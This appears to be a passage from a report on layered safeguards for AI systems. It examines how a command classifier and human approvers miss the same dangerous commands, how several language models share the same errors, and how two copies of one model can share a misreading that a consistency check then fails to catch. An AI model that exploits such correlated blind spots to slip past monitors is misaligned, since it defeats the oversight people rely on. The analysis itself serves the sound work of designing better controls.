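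Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, covered in the previous section, shows how much the failures of two safeguards, a classifier and human approval, overlapped. Based on the reported figures, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The human testers refused 13.6% of all commands, so if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only six. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

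Language models share mistakes too. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, only 17% of the formulas for the manual-override requirement were correct, and four of the six models got it wrong in all five attempts. A majority vote among the six would probably have approved a wrong formula. For another requirement, 63% of the formulas were correct and every model succeeded at least once. Extra attempts can correct occasional slips like these if someone can recognise the right answer, but not a misunderstanding that most of the models share.

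The method Anand and colleagues use to check their rules can miss a shared misreading of the manual. One copy of a model translates the manual into rules, another writes test cases from the manual, and a program looks for disagreements. If both copies misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the program finds nothing. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests does not prove the rules correct.

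A second source is more useful if it depends on different information or fails for different reasons. The Volvo braking system in the Uber test car, for example, did not depend on the operator's attention. REPaIR's reward function can help correct a confused teacher's advice for a similar reason. But if the same person writes the reward and gives the feedback, and forgets the same hazard in both, high rewards will confirm the bad advice.

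Requiring a second checker's approval also blocks more safe actions. If each checker wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions and their mistakes are independent, together they block 9.75%, which gives users more reason to switch one of them off.
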